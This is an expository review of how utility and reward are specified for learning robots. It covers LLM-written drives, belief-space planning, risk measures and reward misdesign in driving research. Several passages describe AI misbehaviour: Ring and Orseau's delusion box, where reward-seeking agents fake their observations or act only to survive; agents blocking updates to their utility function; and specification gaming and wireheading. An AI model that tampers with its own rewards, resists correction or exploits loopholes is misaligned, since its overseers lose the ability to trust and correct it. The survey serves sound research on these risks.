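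The language model's task was easy here, because the purpose named a colour and the list contained three cubes and two boxes. In an office, "learn to handle parcels" should also direct the robot to the lift button and the door handle, because it needs both to take a parcel to the fourth floor. If the model lists only parcels, the robot becomes good at picking them up but doesn't learn to take them to another floor.

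### From a sentence to a set of drives

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) gives language models a larger role. They write the robot's missions, the weight of each mission and the formula for each drive.

The user makes a request in ordinary words and can include a picture of the desired result. One language model restates the request and asks questions until the user confirms that it has understood. A built-in "alignment need" motivates the robot to seek this clarification. A second model divides the confirmed statement into missions, each with a short label and a weight. A third writes a drive for each mission as a line of Python code, whose value must be zero only when the mission is complete and must grow smoothly as the robot gets further from completing it. If the robot lacks the necessary abilities, the system is supposed to reply that the purpose is impossible.

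The researchers tested three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each purpose they wrote 15 vague requests that a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong", for a total of 45. They ran each request with and without a picture, and with and without a dialogue.

They measured understanding by comparing the system's final statement with an ideal description they had written themselves. A program turned each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computed the cosine of the angle between the vectors **a** and **b**:

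similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without dialogue, pictures raised the scores, significantly for the apples and the sorting task, but the statements still fell short of the ideal. With dialogue, the scores were high and stable for all three purposes, with or without a picture. Pictures mainly shortened the dialogue, from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3. Some dialogues without pictures took as many as 11 rounds, which would be tiresome for a single parcel but reasonable for a purpose the robot will keep for months.

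An expert then judged the missions and drives. Dialogue produced a significantly higher share of valid missions, although pictures alone occasionally did better. The drives were nearly as good as those from the ideal descriptions for the apples and the sorting task, but the drives for stacking failed in 6 of 15 cases. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 16 to 68 percent.

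For the final test, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues connected the system to the current version of the Coruña group's architecture, in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. They give one set of results and don't separate the physical robot from the simulated one. They compared the system with a robot driven only by novelty, which didn't have the goal of putting the cylinder in the box. A robot with a reward written by an engineer would have been a more demanding comparison.

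### What similar wording proves

A high similarity score is weak evidence that the robot will do what the user wants. For example, "put the red apple on the right and the green apple on the left" contains the same words if "red" and "green" are exchanged. A vector of word counts would therefore give the two sentences a similarity of 1, even though a robot following the second would put both apples on the wrong side. The program in the experiment is more sophisticated than a word count, but one such exchange in a long paragraph would probably still leave the score high.

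The score also depends on style. The ideal descriptions include details such as "object2" and "x-position > 0.5", which no ordinary user would mention, so part of the initial gap comes from the request's wording rather than its meaning.

The stacking task shows the limits of the measure most clearly. Its statements scored high after dialogue, yet two in five of the resulting sets of drives were invalid. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity left in the statements, which means neither the score nor the user's confirmation had revealed it.

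### Who checks the weights

The negative of the weighted sum of the drives is a utility function. A language model derived it from a sentence the user approved, but the user never sees the function. In the experiment, an expert checked the weights and formulas. The system is meant for people who lack the knowledge to check them, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues don't provide for an expert in daily use.

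The drives published for the ideal apple description show why the check matters. The description asks the robot to put the red apple on the right side of the table, then the green one on the left. The table below applies the published weights and formulas to an invented example. The red apple is at 0.7 on the left-to-right axis, the robot is holding the green one at 0.3, and both are equally far from the front edge of the tabletop.

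| Mission | Weight | Drive while the robot holds the green apple | Drive just after it lets go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Letting go of the green apple raises the total, so a robot that minimised the total would never let go. This wouldn't happen if each mission stopped counting once the robot had completed it. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues don't explain how the architecture combines the drives, but their robot finished its task with the cylinder, so the architecture presumably does something like this. If so, nobody can judge the weights and formulas without also knowing the rule that combines them.

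The weights are also easy to misread as measures of importance. The green apple's missions have higher weights because they come later, and the instructions to the model required later missions to have higher weights. Weighting by order is awkward for the delivery robot. "Parcel on board" comes before "parcel handed over", but keeping clear of people applies throughout the trip, so its weight has to express importance.

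Even when the weights look fair, the choice of units can also hide a judgement, as the size of the parcel shelf did. Suppose a user approves "deliver quickly and keep a metre away from people", and the model gives both missions a weight of 0.5. The second drive is 1 minus the gap to the nearest person in metres, or 0 if the gap is larger than a metre. Squeezing past a visitor with a gap of 20 centimetres adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the total. If the first drive is the remaining distance in metres, getting one metre closer to the desk removes 0.5, so the robot squeezes past. If the first drive is the fraction of a 50-metre route still to travel, the same metre removes only 0.01, so the robot waits, even though the user approved the same sentence in both cases.

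Written drives have an advantage over systems such as RT-2, a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements, because a technician can read them. The drive for the red apple is max(0, 0.5 − x), where *x* is the apple's position from left to right. A technician might notice that this drive is also zero if the apple has rolled off the right-hand edge of the table, provided the robot can still locate it on the floor. A user who can't read the code could judge its consequences instead. The robot might ask, "May I pass within 20 centimetres of a visitor to get one metre closer?" The user would then be approving a trade-off and not just a sentence. Such questions are a cruder form of the break-even questions used to construct utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

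Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also suggest an automatic check, in which the system asks the user another question when repeated runs on the same statement disagree. Clear statements produced essentially the same valid drives on each run, while ambiguous ones often produced different drives. The check would catch a model that switches between metres and shares of the route, but not one that uses metres every time. The experiment used language models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may write better drives, but if they are more consistent, their errors would also produce fewer disagreements for the check to detect.

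## Whether utility can be defined when the robot is uncertain about its world

Expected utility seems to require a robot to know which states it could be in, what could happen next and how likely each possibility is, but real robots know these things poorly. For example, a user who approves "recharge before the battery runs out" hasn't told the robot which charger works, and the robot may be unable to see which one does. Yang lists sensor noise, changing surroundings and mission costs among the reasons a robot's utility estimates are inexact. Some critics go further and doubt that there is always a definite utility to estimate.

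### Two rooms that look the same

The office has two charging rooms that look identical to the robot, but only one has a working charger. Docking has utility 10 at the working charger and 0 at the broken one. As with the two corridors that looked alike, a utility model defined on perceptual states assigns both rooms the average utility, 5.

Defenders of utility answer that utilities should still be assigned to the true states, and that the robot should keep probabilities over those states. If the robot has no idea which room it is in, 5 is the correct expected utility. The perceptual model is wrong because it still gives 5 after the robot has gained some evidence, for instance by remembering that it turned left at the lift.

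The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The robot's belief state *b* gives a probability to every possible true state. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the robot updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

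The sum estimates where the action has probably taken the robot, and the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The sign ∝ means the robot then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot has enough charge for one docking attempt and starts with a belief of 0.5 for each room. From the doorway, it would see a fire extinguisher with probability 0.9 if it is in the room with the working charger, and with probability 0.2 if it isn't. Looking reduces utility by 1 unit, and driving to the other room reduces it by 2.

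| What the robot sees | Probability | Belief that this room's charger works | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinguisher | 0.55 | 0.82 | Dock here | 8.2 |
| No extinguisher | 0.45 | 0.11 | Drive to the other room | 6.9 |

The average is 7.6, or 6.6 after subtracting 1 for looking, while docking at once is worth 5. So the robot should look first, even without the extra reward for information that active inference adds.

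The belief state summarizes everything in the robot's history that is relevant to the future, so the problem becomes a Markov decision process over belief states, with an ordinary value function. Utility is therefore still well defined when the robot cannot observe the full state, but the best action is much harder to compute.

### The cost of planning over beliefs

The belief is a single number with two rooms, but with 1,000 possible states it is 999 numbers, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. A robot with five actions and ten possible observations faces 50 branches at every step, which makes more than 15 billion after six steps.

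Kurniawati (2021) recalls in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* that many roboticists considered POMDPs impractical for this reason. She credits sampling-based solvers with changing this since the early 2000s. They find good policies, though not the optimal one, with reasonable computing resources.

The planner in *How to be Helpful?* (2017), a work on robots that assist people, represents a belief by a set of particles, each one a guess at the true state. If 820 of 1,000 particles place the delivery robot in the room with the working charger, it assigns a probability of 0.82 to being there. The designers can reduce computation further by removing some of the randomness from the planning model and compensating for this while the robot works. The planner then ignores rare events. This does little harm when the consequences of those events are minor, but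 they can include collisions if the robot passes people in corridors.

Belief-space planning has run on physical robots. *Motion Planning in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces (M3P)* (2015) reports that an earlier method worked well on a mobile robot indoors. That method builds a roadmap whose points are beliefs, such as "almost certainly at the lift", and reuses precomputed results when it needs a new policy. The paper itself deals with a robot lost in a world of four identical rooms. The robot's belief has four separate peaks, so a planner that used only the average position could estimate that the robot was inside a wall. *SLAP* (2015) applied repeated replanning in belief space to physical mobile robots.

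More recently, *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) moves planning off the robot. A belief-space planner solves practice problems offline using a simulator, and a policy learns to imitate its plans from raw observations, without an explicit belief estimator. Because long tasks mostly involve continuing the current step, a policy trained by imitation is biased against switching steps. The researchers therefore gave extra weight in training to the moments when the planner switched.

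If the director is equally likely to be in any of ten rooms, the robot will most likely find any one of them empty. A planner that assumes the most likely observation therefore never predicts finding her. Christoffersen and colleagues' planner instead assumes the most likely state. It acts as if the director were in a particular room and replans if she isn't there.

They tested the policy in Scavenger, a domain they designed so that an agent must gather information to succeed. The policy succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, compared with at most 5 percent for reinforcement learning. On floor plans with more rooms than it had seen in training, it still succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. The reinforcement learning agent learned from rewards that the researchers had engineered, so its failure shows how hard such rewards are to write and optimise, but a different reward might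 still work.

Christoffersen and colleagues also want robots to obey rules about what they believe. In their example, a household robot must be confident that a person has everything they need before that person leaves the house. If the robot can already tell from something else in the house that the person needs an umbrella, a reward for the right result gives it no reason to ask, and a learned policy might never look for the person. A decision theorist would accept this if asking couldn't improve the result. An owner who wants the robot to ask anyway values the asking itself, so the utility function has to cover the robot's conduct as well as whether the person has the umbrella.

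### A robot that improves its own readings

Because of the first difficulty, perceptual states seem to be poor evidence. They can also be a poor goal, because a robot may be able to change them directly. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this problem with an imaginary "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent and turns each true observation into any observation the agent chooses. A delivery robot with an arm has a crude delusion box if it can press the recipient's confirmation button itself.

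They consider four idealised agents that learn about their surroundings and have unlimited computing power:

| What the agent seeks | Does it keep using the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set its reward to the maximum |
| A goal defined on observations | Yes | It can produce the required observations |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can make its observations trivially predictable |
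| Knowledge of the environment | No | Observations it made up teach it nothing |

For the reward-seeker, the argument is short. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it would earn without the box. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent could at best earn 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

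P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest deliveries bring an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches to the box once it is 67 percent sure that the box exists. If they bring 0.9, it must be 91 percent sure. A higher reward for honest deliveries delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can make the agent almost certain that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, since only a change to its program can interrupt the maximum reward. They call most of these results statements with arguments, not theorems with proofs. The agents are also far more capable than any office robot. A robot can't manipulate its reward this way if its actions can't affect its sensors, its reward signal or its software. But designers have to establish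 that for each robot, and check again whenever they add an arm or a network connection.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes the usual remedy. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history and then computes utility from the states of that model. In his formula, the utility of a history *h* is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

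where *q* is the model and *z* is a possible course of the model's internal states.

A delivery robot with its battery at 20 percent could tape a picture of a full gauge in front of the camera that reads the real one, or it could drive to the charger and reach 95 percent. The reading would be 100 after taping and 95 after driving, so a robot that values readings tapes up the picture. A robot that values the modelled charge drives, because taping would leave that charge at 20. This works only if the history includes the robot's actions. The battery would seem full from the readings alone, but a model that accounts for the tape gives those readings no weight.

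*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the idea to rewards that come from people. It distinguishes a person's true utility function, which the agent doesn't know, from the reward the person gives and from the possibly corrupted reward the agent observes. The recipient's press of the confirmation button is then evidence of what the recipient wants, but a press by the robot's own arm is not.

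Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples but no general proof. He acknowledges that the designer must describe "battery" or "recipient" before the robot has learned its model, and must hope that something in the model will match the description. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that errors in the model become errors in utility. Updating the utility function along with the model would reduce these errors, but the agent may calculate that blocking the updates would best serve its present utility function.

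*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers the worry about bad models by noting that they cause simpler disasters anyway. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves, whatever their utility function. The point is fair, but such crude errors tend to show up quickly, whereas a delivery robot could navigate for years with an excellent model of corridors and chargers and a slightly wrong notion of "delivered".

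### When the model changes

A learned model also changes, and a utility function over the old model's states may be undefined for the new ones. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a given temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms of the old kind.

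De Blanc's method translates the new model into the old one. For each new state s′, a map φ gives probabilities over the old states, and the new state inherits the average utility:

u_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · u_old(s)

A program chooses φ, together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can predict the other's state changes and observations as accurately as possible. In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. The best map found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, matches the new second and fourth places with the old second and third, and splits the new middle place about equally between those two old places. Under this map, the agent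 still wants to be at the right-hand end.

That result agrees with common sense, but averaging looks less convincing if the inner places matter. If the four old places had utilities of 0, 2, 6 and 10, the five new ones get 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. If the old place had a utility of 6 because it faces the director's door, the new middle place gets 4 for being near a door it doesn't face. The method compares how the models behave and doesn't account for why a place has its utility. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

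The delivery robot could face the problem when it learns to distinguish parcels in a recipient's hands from parcels left on the desk of someone on holiday. Its old model had one state, "delivered", with utility 10. A map based on predictions may assign both new states a utility of 10, and only the people in the office can say whether that is right.

Defining utility over percepts avoids this crisis, since the set of possible readings doesn't change when the model does. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. The designer thus has to choose between utility over percepts, which stays defined whenever the model changes but which the robot may be able to fake, and utility over states of the world, which is harder to fake but has to be translated into each new model. The second is clearly better for a robot with a fixed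 battery and a simple map. For a robot that keeps forming new concepts, nobody has shown how to do the translation reliably without asking people.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

Expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, so calculating it requires a list of them. The statistician Leonard Savage, who founded the version of the theory that uses personal probabilities, restricted it to what he called small worlds. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), he thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Savage explained the restriction with two proverbs. As *Making decisions in large worlds* spells out, you can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large one you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess in this way, according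 to *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an article by his son.

Chess and picnics both have too many possibilities to examine, but for different reasons. A chess player knows the rules that generate every position and lacks only the time to examine them all. Chess programs therefore look some moves ahead and estimate the value of the position where they stop. The delivery robot can do the same by planning as far as the lift and using one number for its prospects on the fourth floor. But nobody can write down rules that generate everything that might happen at a picnic.

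Defenders can add one more outcome to the list, "something else", and give it a probability. Statisticians roughly estimate this probability as the share of past cases whose outcome occurred only once. If 4 of the robot's last 200 trips ended in ways it has met just once, the next trip has about a 2 percent chance of ending in a new way, provided the building doesn't change.

The utility of "something else" is harder to obtain. In the original corridor example, the short corridor had an expected utility of 7 and the long one 6. If 2 percent of the trips through the short corridor end in an unknown way instead of a quick delivery, its expected utility is 6.8 + 0.02 · x, where x is the utility of the unknown. The short corridor remains better as long as x is above −40. An owner may feel able to judge whether it is, but only from what past surprises have been like.

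The problem is permanent in open-ended learning. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines an open-ended process as one that, from time to time and without end, produces elements that an observer considers new. These may be observations, goals or even reward functions.

This rules out a finished list of outcomes but not every utility function. A designer who assigns numbers to features such as injury, damage and delay has already evaluated many events that nobody imagined. If a visitor's dog trips over the robot and hurts itself, the function can score the event because injury already has a number. The purposes of Baldassarre and colleagues, which are meant to hold in any domain, rely on the same idea. This approach fails when the feature is new. A designer who never thought of privacy will have given no number to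 carrying a camera into a confidential meeting, so the function will score the event as harmless.

### Rare disasters and doubtful probabilities

Even with a complete list, the average may be the wrong summary. Suppose one route always costs the office 10 euros in delay. A shortcut costs 5 euros with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot falls down a step and the repair costs 100 euros. The expected cost of the shortcut is 4.75 + 5 = 9.75 euros, so a robot that minimises expected cost takes the shortcut.

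Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask what should replace the average. One candidate from finance is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which averages only the worst fraction α of cases. When α is 5 percent, the shortcut has a CVaR of 100 and the certain route 10. When α is 10 percent, half of these cases are falls, and the shortcut's CVaR is 52.5. The shortcut has the lower CVaR only if α is above 95 percent, so almost any caution of this kind reverses the choice.

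To judge such risk measures, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner has paid a deposit to cover possible costs. The deposit is the measured risk, and they propose six axioms that it should satisfy.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as high |
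| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of 10 euros raises the deposit by 10 euros |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, their joint deposit equals that sum |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit |

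CVaR, the expected cost and the worst possible cost all satisfy the six axioms, and every measure that satisfies the axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs for different values of α. The axioms therefore don't determine whether the owner should allow the shortcut, but they do exclude some popular measures.

One of these adds the variance to the average. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse, yet it scores 3.75 and the second about 3.44, so the robot picks the second because its costs vary less. (They list this measure as satisfying law invariance alone, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because a fixed extra cost leaves the variance unchanged.)

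Another risk measure is the value at risk, the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with a probability of at most α. With α at 5 percent, the shortcut's value at risk is 5, and it would still be 5 if the fall cost a million. Value at risk also violates subadditivity. If each of two robots has an independent 4 percent chance of a 100-euro accident, each has a value at risk of 0, but the chance of at least one accident is 7.8 percent, so the pair has a value at risk of 100. A limit on the probability of exceeding some cost works in the same way. Majumdar and Pavone say such limits suit events that either happen or don't, but the limits ignore how severe the bad cases are.

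### Whether caution belongs in the utility function

Decision theorists reply that a curved utility function, such as the square root of the number of parcels delivered, already expresses caution. If the office's disutility is the square of the cost, the certain route has an expected disutility of 100, and the shortcut has one of 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 523.75. The robot therefore takes the certain route and still maximises expected utility. Majumdar and Pavone accept that reshaping the costs adds some caution, but warn that it can become "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour if the designer isn't careful.

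Their own measures have trouble with decisions in sequence, which a curved utility function handles well. Suppose the office accepts a plan if the costs in its worst two-thirds of cases average at most 20. If the lift works, a plan has equally likely costs of 40, 0 and 0. If the lift is broken, the costs are 21, 19 and 19. The worst two-thirds average 20 in both cases, so the office would accept the plan if it knew the state of the lift. But if the lift works half the time and nobody has checked it yet, the six equally likely costs are 40, 21, 19, 19, 0 and 0. The worst four average 24.75, so the office rejects the plan.

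Majumdar and Pavone describe this type of inconsistency and repair it by applying the measure one step at a time. The robot first calculates the risk for each state of the lift, which is 20 in both, and then the risk of those two numbers, which is also 20. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that the repaired measure is harder to interpret than the risk of a total cost. Expected utility needs no repair, because a plan that scores well enough in both cases also scores well enough on average. But if the curve applies to the whole day's costs, the robot has to keep a running total of them.

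Positive homogeneity is also disputable, although Majumdar and Pavone defend it as a mere change of units, like counting in cents. An office that can easily absorb a loss of 100 euros may go bankrupt if it loses ten thousand times as much, so its owner could reasonably demand more than ten thousand times the deposit. For choices with known probabilities, the curved utility function seems better.

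However, the robot seldom knows the probabilities. With plain expected cost, the shortcut is the better route only if the chance of a fall is below about 0.0526. To distinguish that from 0.05 with reasonable confidence, the robot would need about 27,000 trips, or nearly two years at forty a day. Squaring the costs lowers the threshold to about 0.0075, so the robot no longer needs such a precise estimate here, but the same difficulty arises for rarer accidents with probabilities near the new threshold.

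Here the risk measures have something to add. Any measure that satisfies the first four axioms equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = max E_p[Z], for p in the set

Suppose the robot knows only that the chance of a fall lies between 0.02 and 0.08. If it plans for the worst case in that range, the shortcut has an expected cost of 12.6, and the robot avoids it. CVaR for the worst 5 percent is also a worst case, taken over all distributions that make any outcome at most 20 times as likely as the robot thinks. A Bayesian robot would instead average over the range. If it thinks all the values equally likely, it arrives at 0.05 and takes the shortcut, so its uncertainty doesn't affect the choice unless it can learn more first. With a range from 0 to 1, a robot that plans for the worst case would treat a fall as certain on every trip. No axiom determines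 how wide the range should be, so the owner has to decide how much to distrust the robot's probabilities.

### Too many possible worlds to value one by one

The philosopher John Pollock objects to treating utility as a table of values for whole states of the world. In *Evaluative Cognition*, he considers a world described by just 300 yes-or-no variables. It has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, a trillion times the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. No robot can store a value for each state or compute a policy that covers them all.

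A ranking of preferences is no easier to store, and this bears on the theorem that derives utilities from preferences. Pollock reverses the order. An agent should store numbers for a few features and compute its preferences from them when it needs them. Numbers on a common scale can be added, so the agent can assume that the value of two features together is the sum of their separate values, and store only the exceptions. Positions in a ranking can't be added. With 150 features that matter, he puts the store at about 300 entries, against 2³⁰⁰ for a ranking. (The larger figure includes contradictions such as a door that is both open and shut. Complete descriptions without contradictions number 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, which is just as hopeless.)

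His favourite exception is a bowl of vanilla ice cream, which loses much of its value right after a dill pickle. In the office, lateness might have a value of −2, lateness for the director −5 and lateness of a contract −6. If the director's contract is late, adding −5 and −6 would count the lateness twice, so Pollock's rule subtracts the shared part:

−5 + (−6) − (−2) = −9

If the office thinks this combination is much worse than −9, it must enter the combination as a separate exception. A missing exception is as hard to notice as an unlisted outcome, because the robot still computes a plausible number and acts on it.

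Pollock's argument limits how a robot can store its utility function, but it doesn't show that the function can't exist. DTGolog's mail robot already added up rewards for separate recipients. His case against POMDPs is also weaker now, because he assumes that such planners build the entire decision tree, whereas planners that sample explore only a small part of it. His claim that agents need goals to identify which plans are worth evaluating is stronger, since plans generated at random would mostly be useless.

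A designer can enter the robot's stored values, but the robot also needs the concepts they refer to. Pollock's extreme case is an agent that should value democracy, which requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. If the designer builds in that knowledge, the agent will fail in any world that differs from the built-in one. So Pollock concludes that a sophisticated agent must add to its store of values as it learns. In his view, it must derive the new values from more basic ones, because it can't infer them from the facts. He doubts that human desires can serve as these basic values, because a person may long for foreign travel and then find that she hates the flights and the food.

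## Whether what the robot learns to value matches what was specified

A robot that derives new values from basic ones, as Pollock proposes, may derive the wrong values. Simpler learning robots run a similar risk because they have no direct access to what their designer wants. They receive a reward, learn a value function from it and then act, and a mismatch can arise at each step.

| Stage | In the delivery robot | Possible mismatch with the stage before |
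|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | Prompt deliveries without injuries | |
| Reward | 1 for each parcel, −100 for each collision | The reward tolerates more collisions than the designer does |
| Learned value function | High near occupied desks | The robot has learned to value desks instead of recipients |
| Behaviour | Cuts the corner by the kitchen | The value function favours a wider turn, but the robot doesn't take it |

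McFarland's distinction between the real consequences of behaviour and the function a robot optimises concerned the first mismatch. Google DeepMind (2020) places "specification gaming" there too. If an agent exploits a loophole in its task, the task was badly specified, even if the learning algorithm works perfectly. Improving the algorithm can't close the loophole and may help the agent find it sooner.

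### Rewards that accept a crash

Self-driving cars are a good test of written rewards because researchers have published many rewards for driving and human accident rates are known. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examines ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for information missing from the papers.

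Their most revealing check requires no training at all. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 100 for each collision. If it crashes every 100 kilometres, it earns nothing overall, the same as a car that stays parked. The reward therefore favours driving over parking for any car that crashes even slightly less often than that. The general version uses the break-even probability from the continuity axiom:

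G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the total reward for a trip, and the crash happens halfway. At the break-even point, the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Nine of the ten rewards allowed this calculation. Seven of them had no break-even point, because the trip that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, a car gains 1 for each metre of progress and, according to Knox and colleagues, loses at most 0.00002 for collision damage, which is equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. A half-kilometre trip that ends in a total wreck scores 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

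The other two rewards rank the three trips correctly but accept a very high crash rate.

| | Reward for crossing junctions | Reward for driving in crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Trip length | 20 metres | 40 metres |
| Total for staying parked | −1 | −120 |
| Total for a successful trip | 0.8 | −31 |
| Total for a crash halfway | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| Successful trips per crash at break-even | 5 | 25 |
| Kilometres per collision at break-even | 0.11 | 1.02 |

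(The paper's appendix gives −515.71 for the crash in the last column, but its final figures fit −2,342.) Even under the stricter reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 do. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that, although one came from a racing game and shouldn't be held to the standards of real roads.

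The exact crash rates depend on how a parked car is scored. The reward for crowds subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, so a car that waits out the two-minute limit scores −120. But if leaving the car in the garage counted as 0, even a perfect trip, which scores −31, would be worse than not driving, however low the crash rate. The check is therefore stronger evidence that these rewards don't reflect a considered judgement about safety than it is of the acceptable crash rate each one implies.

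If the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 per parcel and −100 per collision, and delivers forty parcels a day, it can collide every two and a half days and still break even. An owner who would accept only one collision in ten years needs a penalty of about 100,000. With a penalty that large, a robot that is still learning might earn the most reward by never leaving its dock. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably competent policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its true size during training. That size should depend on how bad a collision is, not on how well the robot currently drives.

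### Hints that change the task

Thirteen of the 19 publications also used reward shaping, which rewards behaviour that the designers merely expect to help, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Shaping can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

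Researchers have known since 1999 how to give hints without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ for each state, such as closeness to the right desk, and adds

shaping reward = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state *s* to state *s′*. Without discounting, a robot that goes round in a circle gains nothing, because it loses as much on the way out as it earns on the way back. The approach reward of Dhakan and colleagues lacks this safeguard, which is why pacing in front of a desk could pay.

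Even a measure of the right outcome can be wrong in its details. Suppose a taxi earns reward for the share of the route it covers. A taxi that always drops its passenger halfway would earn the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes. An office would likewise rather have half its parcels delivered than all of them left by the lift.

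One proposal is to express such measures in money so that they can be combined. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. The delivery robot's owner would then have common units, but would still have to decide how much money a bruise is worth.

Later work has not settled the matter. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that research on driving still puts too little emphasis on reward design. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well the preferences induced by a reward agree with a person's own, but the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really think.

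### What trial and error does to a reward

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and trained it again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92 percent of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward this way, and examined the consequences.

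The test was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the last step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The designer wants it to go without hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

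Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, some rewards that had worked well began to perform badly. Rankings of the rewards under different settings were largely uncorrelated. A reward that a designer has adjusted until one robot learns well may therefore fail after a software update that changes the learning algorithm or its settings.

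They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward. Sixty-eight percent overfitted the reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen. More seriously, 53 percent wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended, even though the world was tiny and they knew its rules.

One cause was that the experts tended to grade each situation by how good it was compared with others, whereas a learning algorithm adds up the grades. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for handing over a parcel, which ends the trip, and 0.5 for each step it spends at the right desk with the parcel, because being there is half as good as delivering it. A robot that hands over the parcel after one step at the desk earns 1.5. A robot that waits there for ten steps first earns 6, so the robot earns more by delaying the handover.

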